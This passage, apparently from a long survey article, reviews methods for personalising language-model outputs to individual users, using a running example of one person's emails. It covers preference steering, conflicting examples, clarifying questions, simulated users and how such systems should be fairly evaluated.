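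They chose the easiest pair, so the result is weak evidence about the others. Luxury and an adult audience, for instance, probably go together in ordinary text. Dang and colleagues steered two cultural axes that were also correlated, and the axes remained entangled. The user study in *Steerable Chatbots* avoided the problem by steering one preference at a time.

That study had 14 participants and three ways of setting the strength. In the slider version, people chose a value from −100 to 100. In the calibration version, they compared two answers written at different strengths, and the system moved the less preferred strength towards the preferred one. This was repeated two or three times. In the last version, the system adjusted the strength whenever a user's message sounded dissatisfied, so a complaint about expensive gifts would push it towards budget.

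The slider and the calibration were each on the correct side of the scale for 86% of participants, based on how they had rated their own preferences beforehand. The system that learned from messages was correct for 57%, barely better than chance. Calibration was less precise than the slider, with an average error of 41 points compared with 28. One participant's calibration produced a strong budget preference, and that person then had to keep asking for designer gifts. Participants were not significantly more satisfied with any of the three than with a chatbot they could only instruct in words, though a study of 14 people could have detected only a large difference.

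### Inferring a preference or applying one

Papers describe all of these methods as personalisation at test time or inference time, but some infer a preference from the user's behaviour, and others only apply one that the user has already stated. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* compares related methods and lists whether the user provides text, weights or comparisons. For Amulet, the user provides text. MATO (2026), which adjusts the weights of objectives stated in words, also needs somebody to state the objectives first.

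| Method | What the user gives | What the system infers |
|---|---|---|
| Amulet | A preference in words | Nothing about the user |
| Steering with a slider | A strength for a named preference | Nothing |
| Steering with calibration | Two or three rounds of choices | The strength of a named preference |
| Steering that learns from messages | Ordinary replies | The strength of a named preference |
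| Drift | 50 to 100 preference pairs | Weights on listed attributes |
| T-POP | About 20 to 60 live choices | A reward without named parts |
| UserAlign | About 5 to 20 choices per request | Weights for that request only |

Amulet fails when the steering is too weak or the user described her preference badly, while T-POP may also fail because it learned the wrong preference. A win rate for Amulet therefore doesn't measure whether a system can discover what Ines wants, and a comparison between the two methods doesn't separate how well each infers preferences from how well it steers.

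The two kinds of method can work together. PREDICT could turn Ines's six emails into a checked description, and Amulet could then apply that description at each token. Bo and colleagues suggest another combination, computing a steering direction from a user's ratings of past answers, but they haven't tried it.

None of the methods in the table can use six emails directly. Drift comes closest, because the system could treat each email as preferred to ten of the model's own drafts, as DITTO does. That would give 60 pairs, which is within the range Kim and colleagues tested. But their pairs covered many different answers, while the preferred text in these pairs would always be one of the same six emails, so the weights could easily reflect what those emails happen to be about.

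## What happens when a person's examples conflict?

The methods described so far look for one set of preferences behind all of a user's examples, but the examples may conflict. In March, Ines picked a warm payment reminder over a blunt one, but in May she picked the blunt one. A system has to interpret this conflict before it writes the next reminder. Her examples can also agree so closely that they don't show what she cares about.

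### When examples agree too much

Ines's six emails are all short and friendly, so they don't show whether she cares more about brevity or warmth. To find out, a system has to offer her a choice between a shorter draft and a friendlier one. If it offered a short, friendly draft and a long, stiff one, she would pick the first whichever she cared about more.

Kobalczyk and colleagues call a pair of answers conflicting if two reward functions give different winners. The conflict rate is the share of such pairs in a dataset. The conflict is between two possible objectives, so a conflicting pair doesn't mean the user has contradicted herself.

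They calculate how much a single choice reveals in a simple case. Half of all users always choose the more helpful answer, and the other half always choose the more honest one. Nobody makes mistakes. Each answer's two scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ. If we see one choice by a new user and make the best possible guess about that user's objective, we will be wrong with probability

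error = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / (2π)

The two kinds of user choose differently when a pair is conflicting, so the choice shows which kind of user made it. With any other pair they make the same choice, so we can only guess at random and will be wrong half the time. The error is therefore half the probability that the pair is not conflicting. For scores that follow bell curves, that probability is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, and halving it gives the formula above.

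Kobalczyk and colleagues give this formula for one choice only. The extension to n choices is not in their paper, but it follows from the same argument if the pairs are independent. One conflicting pair is enough to identify the user, so we have to guess only if none of the n pairs conflicts. With a conflict rate of c,

error after n choices = (1 − c)ⁿ / 2

| Correlation between the scores | Conflict rate | Error after one choice | Error after ten choices |
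|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0.05% |
| 0.71 | 25% | 37.5% | 3% |
| 0.988 | 5% | 47.5% | 30% |

We would need about 45 choices to bring the error down to 5% if the conflict rate were 5%. Tsoi and Dönmez found an even lower rate, 2.7%, for helpfulness and correctness, which would leave an error of 38% after ten choices. The rate they found for helpfulness and concision was much higher, at 77.4%, so a single choice would bring the error down to 11%.

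A wrong guess about the objective often does little harm. If the conflict rate is 5%, a wrong guess still predicts 95% of the user's choices correctly, provided that the new pairs resemble the old ones. After ten choices, the chance that we have guessed wrong is 0.30, so the expected share of wrong predictions is 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%. A wrong guess can do more harm when the new pairs are different. Ines's everyday emails can be both short and friendly, but a refusal to a long-standing supplier may have to be one or the other, and her everyday emails won't show which she would choose.

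Kobalczyk and colleagues tested how close NP-BTL, their reward model that turns a user's choices into a vector, comes to the ideal guess. In the artificial setting above, they trained four versions at conflict rates of 100%, 75%, 50% and 25%, then gave each one choice by a new user. All four came close to the lowest possible error, though the error was higher for versions trained on less conflict.

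The second experiment used real answers with scores for helpfulness and honesty. Three versions were trained on datasets of equal size, in which 100%, 75% and 50% of the pairs conflicted. All the test pairs conflicted, so doing well required identifying the user's objective. Every version became less accurate as the share of conflicting pairs among the user's earlier choices fell. The version trained at 50% was also clearly worse than the other two.

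A low conflict rate therefore weakens the evidence about a new user. It also makes the model less likely to learn to use such evidence, because a model that ignores the individual still predicts most pairs correctly.

This is a good reason to ask Ines about conflicting pairs, and methods such as PReF already select questions by how much they would reveal. But the pairs that reveal the most about her priorities are also hard to choose between, so her answers to them are the most likely to seem inconsistent. If she cares about both brevity and warmth, a short draft and a friendly one may seem about equally good to her, and the Bradley-Terry model then predicts that she will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other.

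### Four explanations for the same two choices

At least four things could explain why Ines chose the warm reminder in March and the blunt one in May. The last column of the table shows what each explanation implies if she needs to remind the March supplier again in June.

| Explanation | What happened | What the system should do | June reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | In March she was on the phone and clicked on the wrong draft | Give the odd choice little weight | Blunt |
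| Situation | The March supplier is a family firm she has known for years, and the May supplier is a large company | Keep both choices and learn when each applies | Warm |
| Change | In April her manager told her that suppliers were ignoring her reminders | Follow the recent choices and retire the old ones | Blunt |
| Trade-off | She wants warmth and brevity, and the warm draft was one line longer in March but three paragraphs longer in May | Estimate how much each aim counts | Depends on the extra length |

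If a system assumes that contradictory choices can only come from mistakes, the choices cancel each other out. Suppose Ines clicks on the wrong draft one time in ten. If she seemed equally likely to prefer warmth or bluntness at first, her March choice makes warmth nine times as likely as bluntness. Her May choice is equally strong evidence for bluntness, so it brings the odds back to even. With eight choices for warmth and one against, the odds would be about five million to one in favor of warmth, and the system could ignore the exception.

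A user who picks a warm draft over a blunt one in March, then a blunt draft over a warm one in May, may be trading off warmth against brevity. If so, her choices don't contradict each other. Suppose the warm draft scored 1 point higher on warmth both times, but half a point lower on brevity in March and 2 points lower in May. Her March choice makes sense if warmth has more than a third of the total weight, and her May choice makes sense if it has less than two thirds, so together they narrow the weight to between those two values. With equal weights, for example, the warm draft would be ahead by 0.25 points in March and behind by 0.5 in May.

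The choices alone can't show which explanation is right, because the recipient, the date and the length of the drafts all changed between March and May. More choices will help only if these things vary separately. For example, if Ines picks a warm draft for the family firm in June, a general change of mind becomes less likely. But if all her early reminders went to family firms and all her recent ones to large companies, even a hundred choices couldn't show whether she had changed her mind or was responding to the type of recipient. The record also leaves out some relevant facts, such as the phone call and her manager's remark. The problem of hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe therefore arises within one person as well as between people.

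When a user's examples conflict, a system has to assume that some explanations are more likely than others. If it can treat each email as a separate situation, it will never find a mistake, since any choice could be right for its own situation. But it will never learn that the user writes differently to family firms if it treats every exception as a mistake.

The methods in earlier sections make such assumptions, mostly implicitly. UserAlign strictly eliminates weights, which suits trade-offs but doesn't allow for mistakes. NP-BTL ignores the order of a user's choices, so it can't learn that recent ones should replace old ones. PREDICT checks preferences against her other texts, so it could discard one that holds only for family firms. CIPHER keeps separate notes for each request, which suits preferences that depend on the situation, while SDPO's constant updates suit preferences that change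 over time.

### Estimating how mixed the examples are

A system can also leave the cause open and estimate how mixed the examples are. The variational in-context reward model (ICRM), which Hong and colleagues developed, does this for preference pairs. It reads some of the user's pairs, then a new prompt and an answer, and returns two numbers. The first, u, is a reward, and the second, s, is a score for the amount of evidence. For two answers A and B, ICRM combines them as

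μ = σ(u(A) − u(B))

τ = softplus(s(A)) + softplus(s(B)) + 1

where softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ) turns any number into a positive one. μ is the usual Bradley-Terry probability that the user prefers A. τ, the concentration, sets how firmly the model holds to that estimate. Together they define a Beta distribution, which assigns weight to every possible value of an unknown probability z, in this case the probability that the user prefers A to B. Its two parameters are μτ and (1 − μ)τ, and its mean is μ. For example, if μ is 0.7, the standard deviation is about 0.20 when τ is 4 and about 0.06 when τ is 50.

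If the user chose A, training reduces

loss = −(average of log z) + λ(N) × KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ), Beta(1, 1))

where N is the number of pairs in the prompt and the average is over the model's Beta distribution. The first term is lower when the model gives the user's choice a high probability. The second penalises moving away from Beta(1, 1), which treats every value of z as equally likely and so represents knowing nothing. In the main version, λ(N) is a constant λ divided by N, so the penalty weakens as the number of examples grows.

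Hong and colleagues prove that the penalty limits the model's confidence. For a single target choice, the loss is lowest at

Beta(1 + 1/λ(N), 1)

This is what we would get by starting from complete ignorance and observing the same choice 1/λ(N) times. With λ = 0.1 and one example in the prompt, that is ten observations, so the best μ is 11/12, or 92%, and the best τ is 12. With 16 examples, it is 160 observations, so the best μ is 99.4% and the best τ is 162. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training doesn't limit the predicted probability this way, because its loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 100%.

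The best τ depends only on the number of examples. So in theory, when μ = 0.5, a low τ would indicate too few examples, and a high τ would indicate many examples that disagree. That distinction would be useful to Ines's system, but the experiments don't test it. Also, μ and τ wouldn't show why the examples disagree.

ICRM needs quite a few examples to be accurate. On a general test of reward models, its accuracy was 60.5% with one pair in the prompt and 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model trained on the same preference data scored 70.2% without examples. Adding 64 pairs to that model's prompt lowered its accuracy to 67.8%, so a reward model must be trained to use examples before they help.

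### Matching a mixture

To test ICRM on mixed examples, Hong and colleagues put preference pairs about safety in the prompt, with the choice reversed in some of them. They measured how often the model followed the reversed preference on new pairs about moral dilemmas. By their definition, if 30% of the examples are reversed, a perfectly calibrated model follows the reversed preference on 30% of the new pairs. They tested eleven fractions from 0% to 100% and averaged the gaps between the percentage of examples reversed and the percentage of new pairs on which the model followed the reversed preference.

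The average gap was 0.099 (about 10 percentage points) with 8 examples and 0.076 with 64. A model that followed each preference half the time, whatever the examples, would have an average gap of 0.27, and one that always followed the majority of the examples would have a gap of 0.18. ICRM did better than both, so it does respond to how mixed the examples are. It also beat a language model of the same size prompted to act as a judge. These figures come from the version with the lowest error of the four that Hong and colleagues compared, so they may slightly overstate ICRM's accuracy, but all four beat the prompted judge.

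An ablation on a different set of safety pairs shows how much the penalty contributes. The table gives the average gap, with lower numbers better:

| Training | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, with examples in the prompt | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| ICRM without the penalty | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ICRM with a constant penalty | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
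| ICRM with a penalty that weakens as examples are added | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the penalty. Without it, the models using the Beta distribution did about as badly as one that splits its answers evenly whatever the examples. Weakening the penalty as examples are added improved results with 32 examples but worsened them with 4.

Following a preference 30% of the time is not the same as knowing when to follow it. Suppose Ines wants warm reminders for family firms, which receive 30% of her reminders, and blunt ones for everyone else. A system that makes a random 30% of its drafts warm has matched the mixture perfectly. It is right for 30% of the family firms and 70% of the others, which comes to

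0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%

of all drafts. A system that always writes blunt reminders is right 70% of the time, and one that has learned the rule is always right. The first system has no calibration error, but it is the least useful of the three.

The calibration test can't detect this difference. It reverses a set fraction of the examples regardless of the kind of request, so the model has no rule to find. A more demanding test would reverse the choice only for one topic, such as medical questions, and measure accuracy separately on that topic and on the rest.

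Hong and colleagues' other test of mixed examples is closer to Ines's situation. It uses harmless requests, for which the reward model should score an answer above a refusal, and malicious ones, for which it should do the reverse. They put examples of both kinds in the prompt, in varying proportions. As the share of examples that favoured answering rose, the model became more accurate on the harmless requests and less accurate on the malicious ones. They present this as a smooth trade-off between two objectives, which a user could adjust by changing the mixture.

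But a user who wants harmless requests answered and malicious ones refused doesn't have conflicting aims. The right response depends on the request, so a model that had learned the rule would have nothing to trade off. The 3-billion-parameter Llama version of ICRM moved along a wide range of compromises, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen version had some settings that were highly accurate on both kinds of request. With 32 examples, Qwen's score for the best combinations it could reach was 0.99 out of a possible 1. So the smooth curve partly measures how badly a model applies a rule that depends on the situation. Some of Qwen's success may also come from prior knowledge of malicious requests, and it would have no comparable knowledge of which suppliers Ines likes.

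### Sorting examples by aim

Two recent methods from inverse reinforcement learning assume that demonstrations serve several aims and try to identify the aim behind each one. Researchers tested both on maze and grid navigation and on robot arms, not on language models.

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, study behaviour in which the aim changes along the way. A thirsty mouse in a maze may look for water, then head for home, then explore. The method gives each aim its own reward function. A small recurrent network, which carries a memory forward from one step to the next, reads what has happened so far and estimates how likely each aim is now. (The paper abbreviates the method's name to PRISM, but it has nothing to do with the PRISM dataset.)

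The method assigns each step to the aims in proportion to two things, the network's estimate and how well the aim explains the action:

share of aim k = f_k × π_k(action) / (sum of the same product over all aims)

where f_k is the network's estimate for aim k and π_k is the probability of the action for someone pursuing it. Suppose the network gives Ines's wish for warmth a probability of 0.3 and her wish for brevity 0.7. She then opens with a kind remark, which has a probability of 0.8 under the first aim and 0.2 under the second. The products are 0.24 and 0.14, so warmth gets 63% of the credit for that opening.

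Training repeats three steps:

1. Calculate these shares for every step of every demonstration.
2. Train the network to predict the shares from the history.
3. Fit each aim's reward again, giving each step a weight equal to its share.

In the second step, the network learns which circumstances go with which aim, so it can predict the aim in a new case. ICRM's calibration test leaves out this step.

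An artificial test shows why history matters. A simulated agent crosses a small grid towards a goal, and a hidden frustration counter goes up by one each time it meets a barrier. The chance that it gives up and turns back is 15% times the counter, up to a maximum of 90%. An observer who knows only the agent's position can't predict when this will happen. The network's estimates followed the rising frustration and switched sharply after repeated barriers. It predicted best of the methods compared, though an earlier method with no memory of past steps came close. Results for the recovered rewards were mixed. Compared with a method that uses a single reward, the network had a lower error for the wish to turn back (5.60 against 6.74) but a slightly higher one for the original goal (2.40 against 2.06).

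The test on real animals used recordings of ten mice in a maze with 127 positions. When set to look for three aims, the method found one that led to the water, one that led to the entrance and one that resembled exploration. Its log-likelihood on unseen behaviour was −0.65 (closer to zero is better), compared with −0.87 for a version with one aim and −0.73 for the best earlier method. In recordings of people operating a robot arm, it found four phases, which Sheng and colleagues named approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling.

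Nobody had labelled these aims in the data, but the researchers had to decide how many to look for. On the robot data, predictions kept improving up to six aims, the largest number tested. Sheng and colleagues show four because with more, the segments became too short to interpret. Better predictions don't prove that the extra aims exist. Similarly, a system that sorted Ines's emails into five styles might be describing her habits or splitting one habit into pieces.

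The amount of data is a more basic obstacle. The mouse recordings contained 119,000 steps, with only four possible actions at each, whereas six emails are too few to learn several rewards and a network that predicts when each applies. The method also requires a finite list of states, such as positions in a maze, and emails have no obvious equivalent. Finally, the whole demonstration must be available before the method starts.

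*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) looks for what different people's behaviour has in common as well as how it differs. The demonstrations come from several experts who have different priorities but obey the same hard constraints. Drivers, for example, may prefer the fastest or the prettiest route, but all must stay on the road. The method assigns each whole demonstration to types of expert in proportion to how well each type explains it, then fits a set of weights for each type.

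The method finds the constraints by looking for places that nobody visited and testing whether forbidding them would make the observed routes more probable. Suppose four routes are equally attractive and one crosses water. Each has a probability of 1/4, which rises to 1/3 for the other three if we forbid the water. If all 20 demonstrations avoid the water, the ban makes the whole set (4/3)²⁰, or about 315, times as probable. The method keeps a ban if the improvement is large enough.

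This could help with Ines's emails. If neither her warm reminders nor her blunt ones threaten legal action, for example, avoiding such threats may be a rule that applies in every situation. But the same reasoning can mistake a coincidence for a rule. In the experiments, the method also banned some harmless tiles because no expert had happened to cross them. Similarly, none of Ines's six emails mentions a public holiday, but the system shouldn't conclude that she forbids the subject.

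The evidence that sorting experts by type helped is weak. The test used a small grid with two simulated experts, one who liked grass and one who liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The method's error in recovering the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. But when Shah and colleagues allowed only one type of expert, the average error over 50 runs was also 0.027, and allowing two types reduced it only to 0.023. The fit to the demonstrations hardly changed either. So most of the improvement over the earlier methods must come from something other than telling the experts apart.

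The method also doesn't determine which style Ines needs next. It could assign three of her past emails to a warm type and three to a blunt one, but for a new email it would again provide only a proportion, that half of her past emails were of each type. Sheng and colleagues' network is better suited to choosing a style, provided that its input includes whatever makes her switch, such as the recipient.

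### Changed preferences and questions

If the examples don't show why Ines's choices differ, the system can ask her. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, combine questions before an action with corrections after it. Their method is for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks, such as household robots and shopping assistants. It keeps a written memory for each user and works in three steps:

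1. The agent looks in the memory for relevant preferences. If the request is ambiguous and the memory doesn't resolve it, the agent asks the user and stores the answer.
2. It acts on the request, the memory and any answer.
3. If the result is wrong, the user corrects it. A language model decides whether the correction contains a preference worth keeping and, if so, revises the memory.

The main example covers three days. On the first, a user called Kate asks for her favourite drink. The agent has no record of it, so it asks, and she says Coke. On the second day, she is sleepy and the agent brings Coke, but she says she prefers tea when sleepy. On the third day, it brings tea, but she now prefers coffee and has to correct it again.

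On both the second and third days, the agent brought the wrong drink and had no reason to ask first. From what Kate said, the agent could tell that the first error came from a preference that depends on the situation and the second from one that had changed. If she had only sent the drinks back, it would have had to guess. Similarly, Ines could say "Not for this supplier" or "I'm doing these differently now" after the same edit, but each calls for a different change to the memory.

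Liang and colleagues prove that the agent needs both kinds of feedback. If preferences change and users never correct it afterwards, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks, because the agent keeps relying on an outdated preference. If some requests are ambiguous and it never asks, the mistakes grow in proportion to the number of ambiguous requests. With both, the expected number of mistakes is at most of the order of

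changes of preference + ambiguous requests × m⁻ᵏ

where the agent asks k questions about each ambiguous request, and each question has m equally informative answers. Suppose Ines asks for 1,000 emails, 200 of which are ambiguous, and changes her mind three times. Ignoring constant factors, one question with four possible answers for each ambiguous request gives 3 + 200/4 = 53 mistakes. Two questions reduce this to about 16. But that requires 400 questions, and the formula doesn't count the time she spends answering them.

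The result also assumes that the user corrects the first mistake after every change, and that the correction reveals what she wants. In practice, Ines may fix a draft herself and say nothing. Even if she explains, the system can store her correction as a rule that is too broad or too narrow.

Suppose a user wants warm reminders for one supplier, a family firm, and blunt ones for another, a large company, and she alternates between writing to them. If the system treats each correction as a change of mind and replaces its old note, every draft after a correction will be wrong. If it instead stores a real change of mind as a preference about one supplier, she will have to correct it once for each of her other suppliers, which is annoying but eventually ends. So when the system doesn't know how widely a correction applies, it seems safer to store it narrowly and extend it if she makes the same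 correction elsewhere.

Liang and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robot and shopping tasks, and report that using both kinds of feedback worked better than using either alone. But a choice of drink or product is easier to check than an email, because the right choice is one item from a list and a correction can simply be that item's name.

Asking the user is worthwhile only when the possible explanations lead to different drafts. If Ines needs to remind the family firm in June, the draft should be warm if her preference depends on the recipient, but blunt if she has changed her mind in general. The system could ask whether she still wants to be gentle with that firm, or show her both drafts and record why she chose one. If the reminder is for another large company, nearly every explanation leads to the blunt draft, so the system can write it without asking.

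## Does it work for real people?

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from experiments in which no real user took part. To test a system for Ines without Ines, a researcher would do something like this:

1. Write a description of her, or have a language model write one. It might say that she likes short, direct emails and dislikes small talk.
2. Have a simulated user, prompted with this description, choose between drafts, edit them or comment on them in her place.
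3. Let the method learn from this evidence and write new drafts.
4. Have a language model, often the one that played her, judge from the description whether the new drafts suit her better than ordinary ones.

### What a simulated user can show

Such an experiment can show whether a method finds an existing preference, how many examples it needs, and which of two methods finds the preference sooner. A method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to do better with real people.

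Success with the simulated Ines tells us less, because she wants what her description lists, and we doubted that the real Ines's preferences could be listed. The simulated Ines is also unusually consistent, like Singh and colleagues' simulated users, whose typical choice was as predictable as a 97/3 split. Suppose we start out thinking that a user is equally likely to favour direct or indirect drafts. If she follows her preference 97% of the time, one choice gives odds of about 32 to 1 that she favours the kind she picked. But if the real Ines picks the direct draft only 60% of the time, because so much else about the drafts matters to her, one choice gives odds of 1.5 to 1, and she would need to make about 43 choices, on average, for the odds to reach 32 to 1.

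### PRISM, PERSONA and PersonalLLM

PRISM is the main public source of choices by real people. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers collected it. The 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, though the sample leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people. Each participant wrote a few sentences about how an AI model should behave, and continued each conversation with the model whose first answer they had rated highest. The researchers told the models to keep answers under 50 words. Participants gave 68,371 ratings, about 46 each, in conversations on topics they chose themselves.

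PERSONA, a testbed that Castricato, Lile and colleagues released in 2024, extends PRISM with synthetic judgements. These come from persona prompting, in which a language model uses a description of an invented person to predict which answer that person would prefer.

In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) doubted that persona prompting produces enough disagreement among simulated users. They collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight strong models answer each one, so that people could reasonably differ about which answer was best. They then built simulated users from ten existing reward models. Each user's reward is a randomly weighted sum of the ten models' scores.

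For comparison, they gave 1,000 personas to a reward model. One answer won a majority of votes on close to 90% of prompts with the personas, but on only about half with the weighted users. At least five of the eight answers were the favourite of at least one persona on about 30% of prompts, and of at least one weighted user on about 60%. By these measures, the personas' preferences were only half as diverse as the weighted users', apparently because the model keeps many of its own preferences whichever persona it is given.

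Diversity among the simulated users doesn't make them realistic, since users who chose at random would disagree even more. Zollo and colleagues claim only that their users make a hard enough test for developing methods, not that they behave like people. The test also favours methods such as PReF, which model a user's reward as a weighted sum of base rewards, because every simulated user's reward is a weighted sum of ten scores.

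### Simulated twins

Kirk and colleagues compared simulated users with the people they were meant to imitate. They brought back 530 PRISM participants to compare four models, and had GPT-4o play each of them in the same experiment, using that person's PRISM profile.

The simulated participants put the four models in roughly the right order overall. On individual judgements, they matched their human twins far less well than people matched their own other judgements. They also chose different topics, resembled one another more than the real participants did, and were more influenced by an answer's position. Such a simulation might identify the model most people would like, but it is a poor way to find out whether a system suits Ines in particular. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be better at this.

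Simulated users don't write like people either. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) had a language model reconstruct messages that people had sent to a chatbot. A judge then scored each message from 1 to 5 on how much it resembled a user's writing in brevity, informality and pace of giving information. Over 998 pairs, the real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94, with the largest gap in pace. Methods that learn from a user's replies, such as SDPO, may therefore get more explicit and complete feedback in a simulation than they would from Ines typing "too stiff".

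### Judging on someone else's behalf

A language model can judge well whether an answer fits a written profile. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students read users' profiles and picked the more personalised and useful of two answers. They made 419 judgements, and a language model agreed with their majority choice in 90.14% of cases.

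But the students were not the users. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) compared language model judges with users' own opinions. Researchers tried a personalised tool that reads papers and writes reports, then said which of its outputs they liked. Four language models were given the same papers and reports, plus six examples, and predicted these opinions. The test set contained two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always guessing "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the models did better than that.

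The two results are compatible. The students and the model had read the same profile, so they could agree about what it implied, but users also react to things that no profile mentions.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found the same gap with more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers used 550 real conversations by 50 people and split personalisation into three stages: inferring attributes of the user, choosing the ones relevant to a new request, and writing the answer.

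At the first stage, annotators judged an additional 22% of the attributes problematic when they came from real rather than synthetic conversations. Over half of the doubtful cases were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. Others treated details of the task as facts about the user, such as "five years of marketing experience" from a fictional cover letter. When a small classifier trained on the annotators' labels flagged doubtful attributes and the model revised them, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90% in a sample of 250.

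At the second stage, models marked 20% to 40% more attributes as relevant than people did. For example, a model might simplify Ines's email to her manager because her suppliers read English as a second language.

At the third stage, people judged the personalised answer no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, while language-model judges mostly rated it better. "No better" presumably includes ties, so we can't conclude that personalisation usually made answers worse. The annotators at the first two stages were outsiders reading someone else's conversations, and they agreed only modestly.

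### Benchmarks for reward models

Most benchmarks of personalised reward models have the model choose between two finished answers. In *PersonaFeedback* (2025), human annotators picked the right answer for a written persona, and a reward model passes an item if it scores that answer higher. The model is given the persona, so the benchmark tests whether it can apply a persona but not whether it can infer one.

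*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses real users' questions and past interactions. Each question comes with criteria for what its user wanted from an answer, and human raters had scored these criteria 4.9 out of 5 for how well they matched people's needs. Each question also has two answers, one that follows the criteria and one that doesn't, with general quality kept as similar as possible. A reward model that only rewards good writing should therefore have little advantage.

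Training on large collections of such data can raise scores considerably. In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 1.3 million personalised preference examples and report an average accuracy gain of 17.06% on four benchmarks. Accuracy measures agreement with a benchmark's labels, so what the gain means for users depends on who supplied those labels.

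### Asking the user before answering

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether a model facing a new user asks about the attributes that matter. Its problems come from ten existing benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. For each problem, each simulated user has a hidden profile with a few relevant attributes, what she wants on each, and a weight for each. A language model grades the answer out of 5 on every attribute, and the alignment score is the weighted average of the grades.

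Every model answered under three conditions: with only the problem, after asking the user questions for up to five turns, and with the full profile in its prompt. The main score is

100 × (score after asking − score with only the problem) / (score with the profile − score with only the problem)

If a generic answer scores 3.4, one written with the profile scores 4.4, and one written after asking scores 3.2, the result is −20, which means the model would have done better not to ask.

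This happened in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29.0%), although a few of those scores were within a point of zero. The highest score was 40.3, well under half of the available gain. Models asked only about 1.5 questions on average. Those that asked more tended to score higher, but forcing models to ask more did not help in mathematics and science.

Personalisation also made answers less accurate. Models solved 65.2% of the problems under ordinary conditions, 61.8% with the profile and 60.1% after asking questions. Accuracy fell even with the profile, so the conversation was not the only cause. It fell most in mathematics and improved on some social tasks.

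The benchmark's labels for which attributes are relevant are not very reliable. A language model chose them, and when three people checked 20 scenarios, its choices seem to have matched their majority view on only 61.5% of attributes, where guessing would get about 50%. So a model could lose points for not asking about something a real person wouldn't care about. The 21 models tested were current in 2025, and their successors may ask better questions.

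### Fifty people and nine choices

Singh and colleagues tested FSPO on people after training it entirely on simulated users. They recruited 50 participants, split evenly across genders and continents, through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Participants first chose between two answers to each of nine questions. For each of 11 new questions, they then chose between a baseline's answer and one that FSPO had generated with their nine choices as context. The questions were everyday requests for recommendations and left out politics and values.

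The two baselines were the original 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a version fine-tuned on the varied answers in FSPO's training data. To remove superficial differences, Singh and colleagues made every answer about 250 words long, in plain paragraphs, with the same number of suggestions as the answer next to it. They also randomized the order of the answers.

FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons against the original model (± 1.93) and 72.3% against the fine-tuned one (± 1.34). The headline figure of 70% lies between these. The paper doesn't define the ± figures, but we can estimate the uncertainty in the 68.2%. If all 550 comparisons (50 people times 11 questions) had been against the original model, the 95% interval would run from about 64% to 72%. If half were, it would run from about 63% to 74%. The same person's choices also tend to be correlated, which would widen both intervals somewhat.

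Chance therefore can't explain the result. But participants may have liked FSPO's answers for reasons unrelated to their nine choices. A pooled model had won about as often against the same Llama model with simulated users, but Singh and colleagues didn't include it in the study with people.

### How a method can win without knowing the user

Suppose an assistant's ordinary payment reminders contain a paragraph of padding that everyone at Ines's company dislikes. Half the staff also want a warmer tone than usual and the other half a blunter one. Removing the padding adds 1 to anyone's reward. The right tone adds another 0.5, and the wrong tone takes 0.5 away. The Bradley-Terry model then gives these win rates:

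| Reminder | Reward compared with the ordinary one | Win rate against the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| No padding, usual tone | 1.0 | 73% |
| No padding, the reader's preferred tone | 1.5 | 82% |
| No padding, the opposite tone | 0.5 | 62% |
| No padding, a tone chosen at random | 1.5 or 0.5 | 72% |

In an invented example, a system that got every user's taste exactly wrong would still beat the ordinary assistant 62% of the time, and one that ignored the user and chose by coin toss would win 72%. A system could therefore win about 70% of comparisons with an unpersonalised model without having learned anything about any user.

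Two other comparisons would distinguish the coin-tosser from a system that knows the reader's taste. The informed system would beat the reminder in the usual tone with probability σ(0.5), or 62% of the time, while the coin-tosser would beat it 50% of the time. We could also compare each system's reminder for Ines with the one it wrote for a colleague of the opposite taste. The informed system's reminder for Ines would win with probability σ(1), or 73% of the time, and the coin-tosser's would again win 50% of the time.

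### What a fair test needs

The person who supplied the evidence has to judge the results, and the choices used to test the system must be separate from those it learned from. Separating them can be difficult. Singh and colleagues also tested FSPO on PRISM, where it predicted 82.8% of held-out choices, compared with 61.7% for a pooled model. Other researchers found almost no benefit from personal information on the same data. The FSPO paper doesn't say whether the choices in the prompt could come from the same conversation as the choice to be predicted. If they could, a model shown that someone preferred A to B and B to C could infer that she preferred A to C without learning anything about her taste. Keeping all the choices from each conversation together, either in the prompt or in the test, would prevent this.

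The test also needs a strong pooled baseline, trained with the same method on the same people's data but without their identities, because an untrained model is too easy to beat.

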